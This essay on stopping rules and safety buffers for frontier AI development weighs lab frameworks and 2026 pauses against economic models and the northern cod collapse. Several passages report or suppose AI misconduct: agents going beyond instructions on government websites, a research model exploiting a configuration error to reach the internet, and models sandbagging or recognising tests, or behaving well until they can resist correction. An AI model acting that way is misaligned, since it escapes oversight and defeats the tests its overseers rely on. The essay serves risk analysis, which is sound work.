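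A finished model can become more capable when people find better ways to use it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) studied techniques such as better prompting and giving models tools. Most raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. A model that passes its tests in January may therefore be over the limit by June without further training.

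Finally, halting takes time. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping a whole development programme takes much longer, especially if executives, investors or a government first have to agree that it's necessary.

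### How large a buffer might be

Suppose the lowest credible danger threshold is a time horizon of 1,000 hours. The horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and the developer measures it every three months, so it grows about 1.8-fold between checks. If the measurement could also be too low by a factor of two, the developer needs a buffer of about 3.6-fold and should stop at the first check that shows 280 hours or more.

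A model measured at just under 280 hours may really be at 560, and its successor three months later may be at almost 1,000. Public models had reached 27 hours in late 2026, so at the same pace they would reach 280 in about a year.

The time horizon is useful here because researchers have estimated how fast it grows and how large its measurement error is. It doesn't measure danger, though, and nobody has shown that people lose control at 1,000 hours or at any other horizon. The threshold for losing control can also fall while the model stays the same. If weaker monitoring lowered it from 1,000 hours to 500, the 3.6-fold buffer would shrink to 1.8-fold.

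The calculation so far leaves out hidden ability, later improvements and the time needed to halt. The last three factors in this table are invented to show how quickly the buffer grows when a developer includes them:

| What the buffer covers | Factor | Total buffer so far | Stop at (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth over three months between checks | 1.8 | 1.8 | 561 |
| Measurement error | 2 | 3.6 | 281 |
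| Ability that testers fail to draw out | 1.5 | 5.3 | 187 |
| Later gains from better use | 2 | 10.7 | 94 |
| One month to halt | 1.2 | 13.0 | 77 |

With the full buffer, development would stop in about five and a half months instead of a year.

Multiplying the factors assumes that everything goes as badly as possible at once. This would be unlikely if the three uncertain factors (measurement error, hidden ability and later gains) were independent. Combining them the way statisticians combine independent errors gives a factor of about 2.9 instead of 6, and development could continue to 160 hours. But the factors may not be independent, because a model that deliberately does badly on tests would distort the measurement and hide its ability at the same time.

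Checking every month instead of every three months allows two more months of development before the limit. Eliminating a possible twofold measurement error would allow another 3.6 months, so improving the tests may add more time than running them more often.

The buffer fails if progress speeds up after the developer sets it. If the horizon starts doubling every two months, a model with a true horizon of 560 hours would have a successor at almost 1,600 hours three months later. A developer can avoid this by testing after a set amount of progress as well as after a set time. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, with a sixfold buffer.

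### When to stop for good, and when to slow

A buffer shows how early to stop if 1,000 hours is unacceptable, but not how much risk is worth taking when nobody knows where the threshold is. Economists have studied that question for groundwater, fisheries and the climate, where a resource may collapse at an unknown point.

In *Accounting for Global Warming Risks* (1996), Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel model a catastrophe that occurs if pollution ever reaches an unknown level. Any level already reached without disaster is safe, so only going higher is risky. The best policy is therefore to hold pollution steady permanently if it is within a certain range, and to let it rise if it is below that range.

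The lone developer in the earlier numerical example works the same way. It gains 1 from each point of capability, has 60 plus its current level to lose, and thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If it starts at 10, it should go on to 20 and stop. If it has already reached 35 safely, it has 95 to lose, and the threshold must be somewhere in the remaining 65 points. One more point would bring an expected loss of about 1.5 and a gain of 1, so it should stay at 35. It has no reason to go back to 20, because going back wouldn't make it any safer.

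Tsur and Zemel get a different result if catastrophe can happen at any time, with a probability that depends on the current level. Staying at that level is then dangerous too, and retreating may be right. AI probably poses both kinds of risk. Training a more capable model may cross a threshold once, while millions of running agents create some chance of an accident every day. A stopping rule that freezes capability but lets the number of agents grow would address only part of the danger.

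In *Watch Your Step*, Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger (2014) study a case where the best policy is to slow down gradually. Their simulated policymaker sets a carbon tax without knowing the temperature at which the climate will tip into a worse state. Each year without tipping shows that the temperatures reached so far are safe. The possibility of tipping makes the best carbon tax rise more steeply and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Cutting emissions abruptly is very expensive, so the policymaker reduces them gradually.

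AI developers can stop a training run much faster than a country can replace its power stations, so this reason for slowing gradually is weaker for them. A better reason to slow AI development is that safety researchers may raise the threshold if they have time. Developers who take small steps may also see warning signs that they would miss in a large jump.

### When caution doesn't pay

Stephen Polasky, Aart de Zeeuw and Florian Wagener (2011) show in *Optimal management with potential regime shifts* that the threat of a sudden change doesn't always justify caution. They model a resource such as a fish stock, and the best response depends on what the manager can influence and what would be lost:

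- If the manager's own use makes the change more likely, and the change would make the resource grow more slowly, the manager should use less.
- If the manager can't affect the chance of the change, and it would only slow growth, the threat makes no difference to current use.
- If the manager can't affect the chance, and the change would destroy the whole stock, the manager should use more now, before it's gone.
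- If the manager's use makes a total collapse more likely, the result is ambiguous. Using less makes collapse less likely, but the chance of losing everything also makes it less attractive to save for the future.

A state that is certain its rival will cross the threshold is like a manager who can't prevent the stock's destruction. It may decide to take whatever benefits it can from AI before the disaster. An assessor who hears this argument from an official should check the premise that the state can't prevent the disaster, because a state at the front of the race does affect the risk.

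### What a developer can learn by waiting

Losing control of AI could be irreversible, which makes information that arrives beforehand more valuable. Suppose the next model is worth 20 if people keep control, but there is a 10% chance of losing control, with a loss of 100. Going ahead now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8. Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 18, but a new test would show by then whether the model was safe. The developer would go ahead only if the model passed, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

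Even a test that caught only half of the dangerous cases would make waiting worth 11.2. But if the developer learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth only 6.2, less than going ahead immediately. A developer that pauses therefore needs a plan for learning about the danger in that time. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards.

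If harm takes time to appear, waiting provides information even without a new test. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Matti Liski and François Salanié model a situation in which an earlier step may already have triggered a catastrophe that nobody can see yet. They find that the best policy can be to stop, wait to see whether anything happens, and then resume. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the last step crossed the threshold and, if it did, a 50% chance of visible harm within six months. After six months without visible harm, the probability that the step crossed the threshold falls to about 5%.

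### Choosing a stopping rule

A developer that judged each new model as it came would be deciding whether to stop at the moment it most wants to continue. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Saunders' Principles for the AGI Race* for adopting principles that would be good for anyone in a similar situation to follow. Some of his principles would limit the damage if a developer wrongly believes it has to race.

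The simplest rule is to stop when a danger sign appears. Developers give up nothing until something goes wrong, and a dramatic incident may persuade people who would ignore a forecast. The rule typically fails because the sign comes too late or never comes, as with an AI that behaves well until it can resist correction. Developers can also explain signs away. OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents in 2026, and stopping development after every one would have been unworkable, so someone has to decide which incidents are serious enough to justify stopping.

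Developers can instead stop until they have shown that the next step is safe. This rule doesn't depend on noticing a danger in time. OpenAI's *Our principles* anticipates similar periods, in which the company works with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. The rule typically fails because the standard of proof slips. Nobody can prove that a new model is completely safe, so the developer has to decide how much evidence is enough while its staff and investors wait.

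Outside control over that decision would help. In June 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory testing for loss of control, automated AI research and other risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A government agency would face less commercial pressure, but it might face more to stay ahead of a foreign rival.

A third option is to stop at a fixed date or quantity, such as an amount of training compute. This is the easiest kind of limit for outsiders to check, and it doesn't require the developer to recognise danger. But the limit may have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Better methods can keep raising capability under a compute limit. A limit set too low would also block harmless models and lose support.

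On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a rule that keeps each new frontier model out of the company's work on later models for its first 14 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If each generation took three months and a new model would otherwise help from its first day, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 15%, while a 90-day wait could double it. Amodei said that even a short wait would keep a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and that the company may lengthen the 14-day wait.

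Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei described the delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular security incident (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A developer can plan such a delay, so it doesn't interrupt work already under way as a pause after an incident would.

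If a danger might arrive suddenly, a fixed limit or a requirement to show safety is probably a better main rule than waiting for danger signs, but those signs should still be a reason to stop sooner.

### The laboratories' own frameworks

The leading laboratories have published frameworks that link a model's capabilities to the precautions it needs. Newton notes that most of Anthropic's leading rivals have copied its Responsible Scaling Policy in some form. All three frameworks below allow a laboratory to change course if its rivals are less careful.

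Anthropic originally promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now promises to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If a rival is ahead, Anthropic no longer has to stop on its own.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development for models with Critical capability. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. If another developer releases a High-capability system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that this wouldn't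 meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the upper level, Critical, for cybersecurity capability. It required its strictest security for work involving Astra and left many workloads paused, but some training and testing continued under the new controls. It also said it would revise the framework. OpenAI decides for itself when it has done enough. Halting until the company has specified safeguards is a weaker rule than halting until outsiders agree that the safeguards work.

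Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels as a buffer for growth between rounds of testing, so that a warning should come before a model reaches a critical level. The company wrote in 2025 that some precautions do much less good unless the whole industry takes them, and that its own adoption of the framework might depend on what its rivals do.

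These exceptions are understandable, but together they could leave no laboratory restrained. If two laboratories each believe that the other is ahead, a rule that binds only the leader restrains neither. If one then relaxes its safeguards because a rival has, a third can cite both to justify relaxing its own. An assessor should ask who decides that a rival is ahead, what evidence they need, and whether the original limit returns when the rival slows down.

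### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic stated that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

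Acting on expected progress builds a buffer into the rule, because a forecast can settle whether the rule applies earlier than a measurement can. If a developer waits to measure a speed-up, faster progress is already under way by the time it has the result. The developer may also get stuck arguing over small differences, as when METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures that Anthropic had summarised as less than two.

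But a forecast is also easier to adjust. A company that wanted to avoid a limit could predict slightly slower progress, and outsiders would have trouble proving it wrong, especially if the company redacted much of the relevant evidence, as Anthropic did. Anthropic used its forecast to declare the limit met, which is some evidence of good faith. But meeting the limit did not stop development, and Anthropic still planned to begin pretraining its next model in January.

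### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused training of its latest models on 25 September 2026. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed a review of summer incidents in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. One group of agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Another reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online.

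Later accounts give a more specific trigger. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. The trigger matters for judging the stopping rule because a pause prompted by the government-website incidents would have come months after them, while one prompted by the September escape would have been a much quicker response.

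Condon counted this as OpenAI's second halt in three months. After the Hugging Face attack in July, the company had stopped running its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

After a danger sign led OpenAI to pause training, the company said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. Four weeks later it announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters. OpenAI thus ended the pause based on its own confidence in its safeguards.

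*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months elsewhere and OpenAI made no progress for four weeks, its rivals' time horizons would have grown by about 19% relative to its own. The real loss was probably smaller, because a training pause doesn't stop all research. Safeguards also require continuing resources. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring required computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

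Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a pause is about safety. In an August article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, Liu Xiaojie's *"Slamming on the brakes", OpenAI suspends frontier training for two weeks* (2026) quoted online critics who suspected that laboratories might use safety pauses to explain disappointing training runs. Others asked what evidence would show users that OpenAI had met its own standard. Independent evaluators inside the company could answer both questions if they can see the training results and publish their findings.

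### Whether a one-sided buffer hands over the lead

The main objection to buffers is that only careful developers keep them. If a careful laboratory stops early, a less careful one may take the lead and cross the threshold anyway. Anthropic has used a similar argument to justify developing powerful AI. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, it calls doing so a "calculated bet" that safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. Trump applied the argument to countries after Xi's visit, telling reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot.

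The objection can be correct. Suppose a careful laboratory would face a 10% risk of losing control if it raced and stayed ahead, but only 4% if it kept a buffer and stayed ahead. If a careless rival took the lead, the risk would be 30%. The buffer reduces the total risk only if the chance of losing the lead because of it is below about 23%. If that chance is 50%, the total risk rises from 10% to 17%.

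With these figures, the objection holds only if the leader is much more careful than its rival and its buffer makes losing the lead fairly likely. Laboratories can't all be more careful than their rivals, though each can believe that it is. If the risk were the same whoever led, a buffer could never make things worse in this example.

A developer that is well ahead can keep a buffer for some time without losing its lead. The 3.6-fold buffer equals about six and a half months of progress. If the United States were a year ahead of China, it could stop at 280 hours and have a year to improve its tests and negotiate before China caught up. The argument against slowing down is therefore weakest for a developer with a large lead. When two laboratories are almost level, the leader has far less time before the other catches up.

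Amodei also replies by arguing that a company can start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible. New recruits at Anthropic tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and those companies then become more interested in it. He thinks this works best for the leading company, though he admits that leading also speeds up the field. There is some evidence for the effect. After Anthropic accepted evaluators working inside the company, OpenAI said it would do the same.

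Companies seem less likely to copy each other's costly pauses. Days before OpenAI announced its August slowdown, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough to continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic announced its delay in November, after OpenAI had resumed. Each company therefore slowed down mostly alone, and neither could count on the other to match it. Altman had discussed a coordinated pause with staff in September, but agreement with competitors looked difficult, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

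A buffer may also set a developer back less than the accident it prevents. OpenAI said its security work after the Hugging Face attack involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", and two months later it had to stop again. A developer that had slowed down earlier might have lost less time overall. This argument applies only to accidents that the developer survives and whose losses it bears itself. If others bear most of the damage, competition still favours a buffer that is too small.

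## Checking buffers against the record of fishery collapses

Fishery managers have spent decades trying to keep fishing short of a threshold that nobody can locate. A crew that takes more fish keeps the profit, while everyone who fishes the stock shares the damage if it collapses. The stock may have a level below which it can't recover. Scientists learn little about that level from a stock that has always been healthy, because they haven't seen how well its fish breed when few remain. Jensen and colleagues (2012) therefore encourage ecologists to "never let a crisis go to waste" and to study failed fisheries.

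Games with fishers can test how small groups share a stock. Real fisheries also show what happens when scientists misjudge the stock and ministers have to answer to voters.

### The collapse of the northern cod

Northern cod live off Newfoundland and Labrador, in eastern Canada. In the century before 1950, boats took about 250,000 tonnes a year without obvious harm, according to Emery's *The Northern Cod Crisis* (1992), a briefing for Canada's Parliament. Large trawlers, mostly European, then pushed the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock collapsed for the first time.

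In 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles and sharply reduced foreign catches. The stock began to recover, and the government planned to take about a fifth of the catchable fish each year. Companies borrowed heavily to buy boats and build processing plants. In 1982 a federal task force was still projecting a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987, far more than the stock ever supplied.

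Scientists estimated the stock from research surveys and from how much commercial trawlers caught for a given effort. The surveys always gave the lower estimate. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, explains that assessors usually settled about halfway between the two because they had no basis for trusting either source more. All three were government scientists, and Baird and Bishop had carried out the 1987 assessment.

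That assessment put the stock at about 1.5 million tonnes. Three years later, the same scientists concluded that the 1986 stock had been only about 60% of what they had estimated. An unusually high survey in 1986 had misled them. They had some reason to doubt the low surveys of 1984 and 1985, when the water was very cold, and this made them too ready to believe the high one.

| Year | Catch limit (thousand tonnes) | Total catch (thousand tonnes) |
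|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135 | 138 |
| 1984 | 266 | 232 |
| 1988 | 266 | 269 |
| 1989 | 235 | 253 |
| 1990 | 199 | 219 |
| 1991 | 190 | 150 |

In January 1989, federal scientists advised cutting the catch limit to 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000, partly to "minimize job losses", and boats exceeded that. By 1991 the limit was too high to protect the stock, and the catch was well below it.

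An independent panel led by Leslie Harris reported in February 1990 that fishing had been killing cod at no less than twice the planned rate since 1977. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) describes the scientists as "lulled by false data signals". They had paid too little attention to inshore fishermen, who worked from small boats near the coast and doubted that the stock was growing. The inshore catch had fallen by about a third between 1982 and 1986.

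The Northern Cod Review Panel wanted fishing mortality cut from at least 0.45 to 0.30 immediately, and to 0.20 as soon as possible. If nothing else killed any fish, these rates would remove about 36%, 26% and 18% of the stock in a year. In its full report, the panel warned against "walking the very edge of the precipice", since even a small change in ocean conditions could reduce what the stock could support. The minister rejected a further cut for 1990 because of the hardship it would cause.

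Even the panel underestimated the danger, seeing no immediate threat to the stock's survival. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, a report written shortly before the fishery closed, forecast "further growth of the stock" if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes. By 1992 the spawning stock was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier. On 2 July the government announced a two-year moratorium, which put about 19,000 fishermen and plant workers out of work.

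Canada also had rivals it couldn't control. About 3% to 5% of the stock was usually outside the 200-mile line, where European boats kept fishing despite an international moratorium. The European Community argued that a ban there couldn't be justified while Canada fished the same stock inside the line. The Community's official catch figure for 1991 was about 40% lower than Canada's surveillance estimate.

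### Why catch rates stayed high

Commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Baird and colleagues attribute this partly to more efficient boats. Cod also gather in dense shoals, which hid the later decline.

In the research surveys analysed in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, the share of tows that caught less than 100 kilograms rose from 76% to 97% between 1981 and 1992, while the share that caught 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22% to 2%. The share that caught more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5% until 1992, then fell to zero.

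Commercial trawlers search for shoals rather than sampling the sea at random, so a crew that can still find one of the remaining shoals may catch as much per hour as before, even if the surrounding water is almost empty. Clark and Mangel showed in 1979, using models based on tuna fishing, that catch rates might not follow abundance when fish gather in shoals.

*Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?* warns that researchers haven't tested all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data. Catch rates misled the assessors, but so did the 1986 survey. The surveys were still the better guide overall, and the assessors discarded much of the surveys' warning when they settled on an estimate between what the surveys and the catch rates indicated.

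### A slow and disputed recovery

The moratorium was meant to last two years but lasted 32, although small inshore fisheries operated in most of those years. The spawning stock was at its lowest in 1995, grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, and then hardly changed until 2024.

Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 after scientists revised their model and redefined the limit reference point, the stock size below which they think serious harm occurs. The old limit was the average spawning stock of the 1980s, as Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Assessment of Northern Cod (NAFO Divisions 2J3KL) in 2021* (2022) explains. The new one is 40% of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustained catch. These two changes took the cod out of the "critical zone" after eight years in which the stock had grown little.

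Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates the 2026 spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, 2.3 times the new limit, and gives a 70% chance that the stock was in the "healthy zone". FFAW-Unifor, the fish harvesters' union, welcomed the result in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026). Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* attributes the result largely to revised benchmarks and says there are not meaningfully more cod in the sea.

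The assessment partly supports both. Its estimate of the spawning stock rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2026, but the department acknowledges that part of the improvement in the stock's status comes from revised reference points. The department's scientists also left out tagging data from 2020 onwards because the data conflicted with the surveys and reported catches, for reasons they don't yet understand.

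Authorised catches doubled from about 21,000 tonnes in the first season to 43,000 in the second. The department projects that keeping them at 43,000 would leave a 3% chance that the stock would be back in the critical zone by 2029. Doubling them again would raise this to 8%.

### Whether the cod crossed a biological threshold

When a fish stock shrinks, the remaining fish usually have more food, so each leaves more surviving young. At very low numbers this effect can reverse, which biologists call depensation or an Allee effect. Fish may have trouble finding mates, for example, or predators may eat a larger share of a small generation. If breeding success falls far enough, the stock has a threshold below which deaths exceed births and it keeps shrinking even without fishing.

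Biologists disagree about how common such thresholds are. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman) examined 20 cod stocks and found that spawners could still produce many potential replacements when their numbers were low. It concluded that a lack of resilience hadn't caused the collapses, and found that fishing had been very heavy in the years before them. By contrast, *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* (Möllmann, Cormon and colleagues, 2021) found statistical evidence that cod in the western Baltic had crossed a tipping point into a less productive state. It adds that fishery managers still largely ignore such abrupt changes.

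Both could be right about different stocks. The northern cod's partial recovery suggests that it hadn't passed a point of no return. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) reported that cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence have been in the critical zone since 1990 and were at 30% of their limit in 2025. That fits a threshold of this kind, but predators or poor ocean conditions could also explain it.

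The cause of the northern cod's collapse is also disputed. *What Can Be Learned from the Collapse of a Renewable Resource?* (Hutchings and Myers, 1994) blamed overfishing and rejected environmental explanations. But the 2026 assessment estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing peaked around 1992–94, at a rate that would kill about 92% of cod aged five or older in a year.

An earlier analysis had also attributed the collapse to natural deaths. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, questioned that analysis's assumption that survey errors were independent across age groups. If one survey overcounts every age group, the next may seem to show a sudden rise in deaths.

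A manager would have needed a larger buffer whether fishing or a bad period in the ocean caused the collapse. Either the catch limits were much too high, or heavy fishing had left the stock with too little margin to survive the bad period.

### Limits, targets and harvest rules

Many managers now decide in advance how catches should fall as a stock shrinks. A typical harvest control rule has a limit reference point, L, below which fishing stops, and an upper reference point, U, above which boats may take the maximum share of the stock. Between the two, the permitted share changes in a straight line:

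permitted share = maximum share × (stock − L) / (U − L)

Suppose a stock of 500,000 tonnes would give the greatest sustained catch. Canada sets L at 40% of that level and U at 80% for northern cod, which here would be 200,000 and 400,000 tonnes. If the maximum share is 20%, the rule gives these catches:

| Stock (tonnes) | Permitted share | Permitted catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 20% | 80,000 |
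| 300,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 240,000 | 4% | 9,600 |
| 200,000 or less | 0% | 0 |

The rule cuts catches much faster than the stock falls, so boats should take very little by the time the stock nears the limit. But the rule depends on a good estimate of the stock. If scientists repeated the error of 1987, they would report 400,000 tonnes when the stock was 240,000. The rule would then let boats take 80,000 tonnes, a third of all the fish, when a correct estimate would allow less than 10,000.

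The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises European governments, adds a buffer for this kind of error. It multiplies the limit by e^(1.645σ), where σ measures the uncertainty of the stock estimate. A stock estimated to be at the resulting level should have only about a 5% chance of actually being below the limit. With a commonly used σ of 0.2, the buffer is a factor of about 1.4. The 1987 estimate of northern cod was too high by more than that, a factor of about 1.7.

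Canada still hasn't defined a target or a maximum removal rate for northern cod, so the reopened fishery has a limit without a complete rule for staying above it. This has probably done little harm so far, because fishing removes only about 4% of the older cod each year.

### Holding stocks well above the greatest yield

Roughgarden and Smith (1996), in *Why Fisheries Collapse and What to Do About It*, argue for keeping a stock at about three quarters of its unfished size. In the standard model, half the unfished size gives the greatest sustained catch. The stock's yearly growth is:

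growth = r × N × (1 − N/K)

Here N is the stock, K is its unfished size and r is its maximum growth rate. Suppose K is 1,000,000 tonnes and r is 0.4. At 500,000 tonnes, the stock grows by 100,000 tonnes a year, and boats can take that much without shrinking it. At 750,000 tonnes, they can take only 75,000 tonnes a year.

If a cold year kills 50,000 tonnes of fish in each stock and the catches stay the same, the smaller stock falls to 450,000 tonnes. It then grows by 99,000 tonnes a year, less than the 100,000 the boats take, so it keeps shrinking, slowly at first and then faster. The larger stock falls to 700,000 tonnes and grows by 84,000, more than the 75,000 the boats take, so it recovers. Because the boats take a quarter less from it, the larger stock can lose nearly two thirds of its fish, down to just above 250,000 tonnes, and still recover.

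A manager who cuts catches promptly needs a smaller buffer. *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets* explains that when conditions vary unpredictably, it is better to choose a population size to maintain and take only the surplus than to aim for a fixed catch. If the target population were 500,000 tonnes, boats would take nothing from a stock of 450,000. But managers would need reliable estimates of the stock and a minister willing to close the fishery.

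A large buffer also reduces the catch more when boats take several species together. Hilborn and colleagues (2012) studied 34 stocks of bottom fish off the US West Coast, where trawlers can't easily target one species at a time. To protect six depleted kinds of rockfish, boats may have to leave fish from healthy stocks of other species in the sea.

### Whether the rules work

The cod stock in the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, fell rapidly in the late 1980s because of heavy fishing and a shortage of young fish. Managers imposed strict measures in 1990, the same year that Canada's minister rejected a further cut, and the stock recovered fairly quickly. *Learning from History* (1996), by the Canadian advisory council FRCC, partly credits the measures but also points to favourable natural conditions. The fish grew faster and matured earlier, which made the spawning stock seem to recover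 faster than it did.

Haddock on the Grand Banks, off Newfoundland, had a similar chance to recover in the early 1980s, when a very small stock produced two large generations. Boats caught these fish as soon as they reached commercial size, and the stock didn't recover.

Harvest rules seem better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one. Cod off southern Newfoundland have been in the critical zone since 2000, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada expected them to remain there in 2026 even though managers had adopted a formal procedure for setting catches. This is only weak evidence against using such rules early, because the stock was in trouble long before managers adopted it.

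The broader record is more encouraging. In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (2020), Hilborn and colleagues found that stocks supplying about half the world's reported marine catch were, on average, increasing in abundance. Regions with less developed management had heavier fishing and fewer fish. Those regions may also differ in other ways, such as wealth, so management may not explain the whole difference.

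### What carries over to AI

Northern cod assessors relied partly on a measure produced by fishing, and it looked good until shortly before the collapse. AI developers could make the same mistake by relying on sales or coding output, which can keep rising while people become less able to monitor the models. An assessor should give more weight to evidence gathered to find danger, and be suspicious of compromises between a reassuring measure and an alarming one.

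The cod collapse also shows that a buffer can be lost when the person who sets the limit doesn't follow the scientists' advice. By 1989 the scientists had found their mistake, but the minister still allowed almost twice the catch they advised, because thousands of jobs depended on it. A laboratory that has borrowed to build data centres for its next model is in a similar position to a fleet with loans to repay. It should agree to its limit before it makes those commitments, and somebody who doesn't depend on the money should decide whether to relax the limit. There may be good scientific reasons to move a limit, as there may have been for the cod in 2023, but an assessor should report progress against the old limit as well as the new one.

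The comparison with AI fails in several ways, most of which make AI harder to manage. Scientists can survey a fish stock and later reconstruct how large it was, but there is no agreed measure of how close AI is to the danger threshold. Canada could close its fishery and leave the cod to breed, but if people lost control of an AI system, leaving it alone would hardly restore it, and nobody can recall a model once its files have spread.

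Fishery scientists have many collapsed stocks to learn from, yet the northern cod collapsed a second time within about 20 years of the first. After a severe loss of control over AI, people might not get another chance to apply what they learned.

Another difference is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave well because of it, whereas the shoaling cod misled the assessors unintentionally.

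AI is easier to manage than a fishery in one respect. A fish stock can shrink because of cold water or seals even when nobody fishes, but an AI model doesn't train its own successor if people keep control and stop the work. A halt before the danger threshold could therefore be more effective than a fishing ban, although better ways of using existing models could still raise their capability.

These differences make fishery buffers a poor upper limit for AI buffers. Experienced scientists with years of surveys overestimated the northern cod stock by a factor of about 1.7, even though they were measuring something that could not deliberately deceive them. An AI developer would need strong evidence to assume its own error was smaller.

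## Choosing a line that rivals can agree on

A buffer that one developer sets for itself does little good if a rival carries on past it. Rivals who fear losing control need to agree on a visible line that each of them can recognise. They can't place it exactly at the danger threshold, because nobody knows where that is, so they have to choose it partly for how well they would all keep to it.

### Why a conspicuous line can hold

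In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City without communicating beforehand. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People chose the booth because they expected the other person to think of it too, not because it has any special merit as a meeting place. Schelling called such a choice a focal point.

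He argued that rivals find limits in much the same way, even when they can't negotiate. An army may stop at a river because both sides see it as the obvious place to stop. If the army advanced a mile past the river, the enemy would have no reason to expect it to stop there rather than ten miles later. The best limits are therefore discrete, so that nobody can cross them only slightly.

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas, but neither used it on the battlefield against the other. A rule of "no gas" avoids the need to judge whether a particular gas attack is allowed. If the two sides had tried to permit some uses, for example only against troops or only in defence, each would have had to make that judgement, and a mistake could have started unrestricted gas warfare.

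The line between nuclear and conventional weapons has held since 1945, although it doesn't always match how much damage the weapons do. In the 1960s the United States deployed a small nuclear weapon, the Davy Crockett, with the explosive power of 10 or 20 tons of TNT. The most powerful US conventional bomb today has the power of about 11 tons. Firing one Davy Crockett might have done no more harm than an ordinary bombardment, but it would have ended the rule that nobody uses nuclear weapons, and no later stopping point would have been as obvious.

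These limits held partly because they were conspicuous, but also because each side feared that its enemy would retaliate in kind and many officers doubted that gas would help them win. Japan did use gas against China, which couldn't retaliate with gas. The two cases are therefore better evidence about rivals who can hurt each other than about a leader and a distant follower.

The climate target of 2 °C is also a conspicuous round number, but it did little to restrain anyone. The European Union adopted it in 1996, and almost every government accepted a version of it in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by more than half between 1996 and 2024. Warming depends on everyone's emissions over decades, so no country can cross 2 °C by itself or on a particular day, and each government can argue that its next power station hardly matters.

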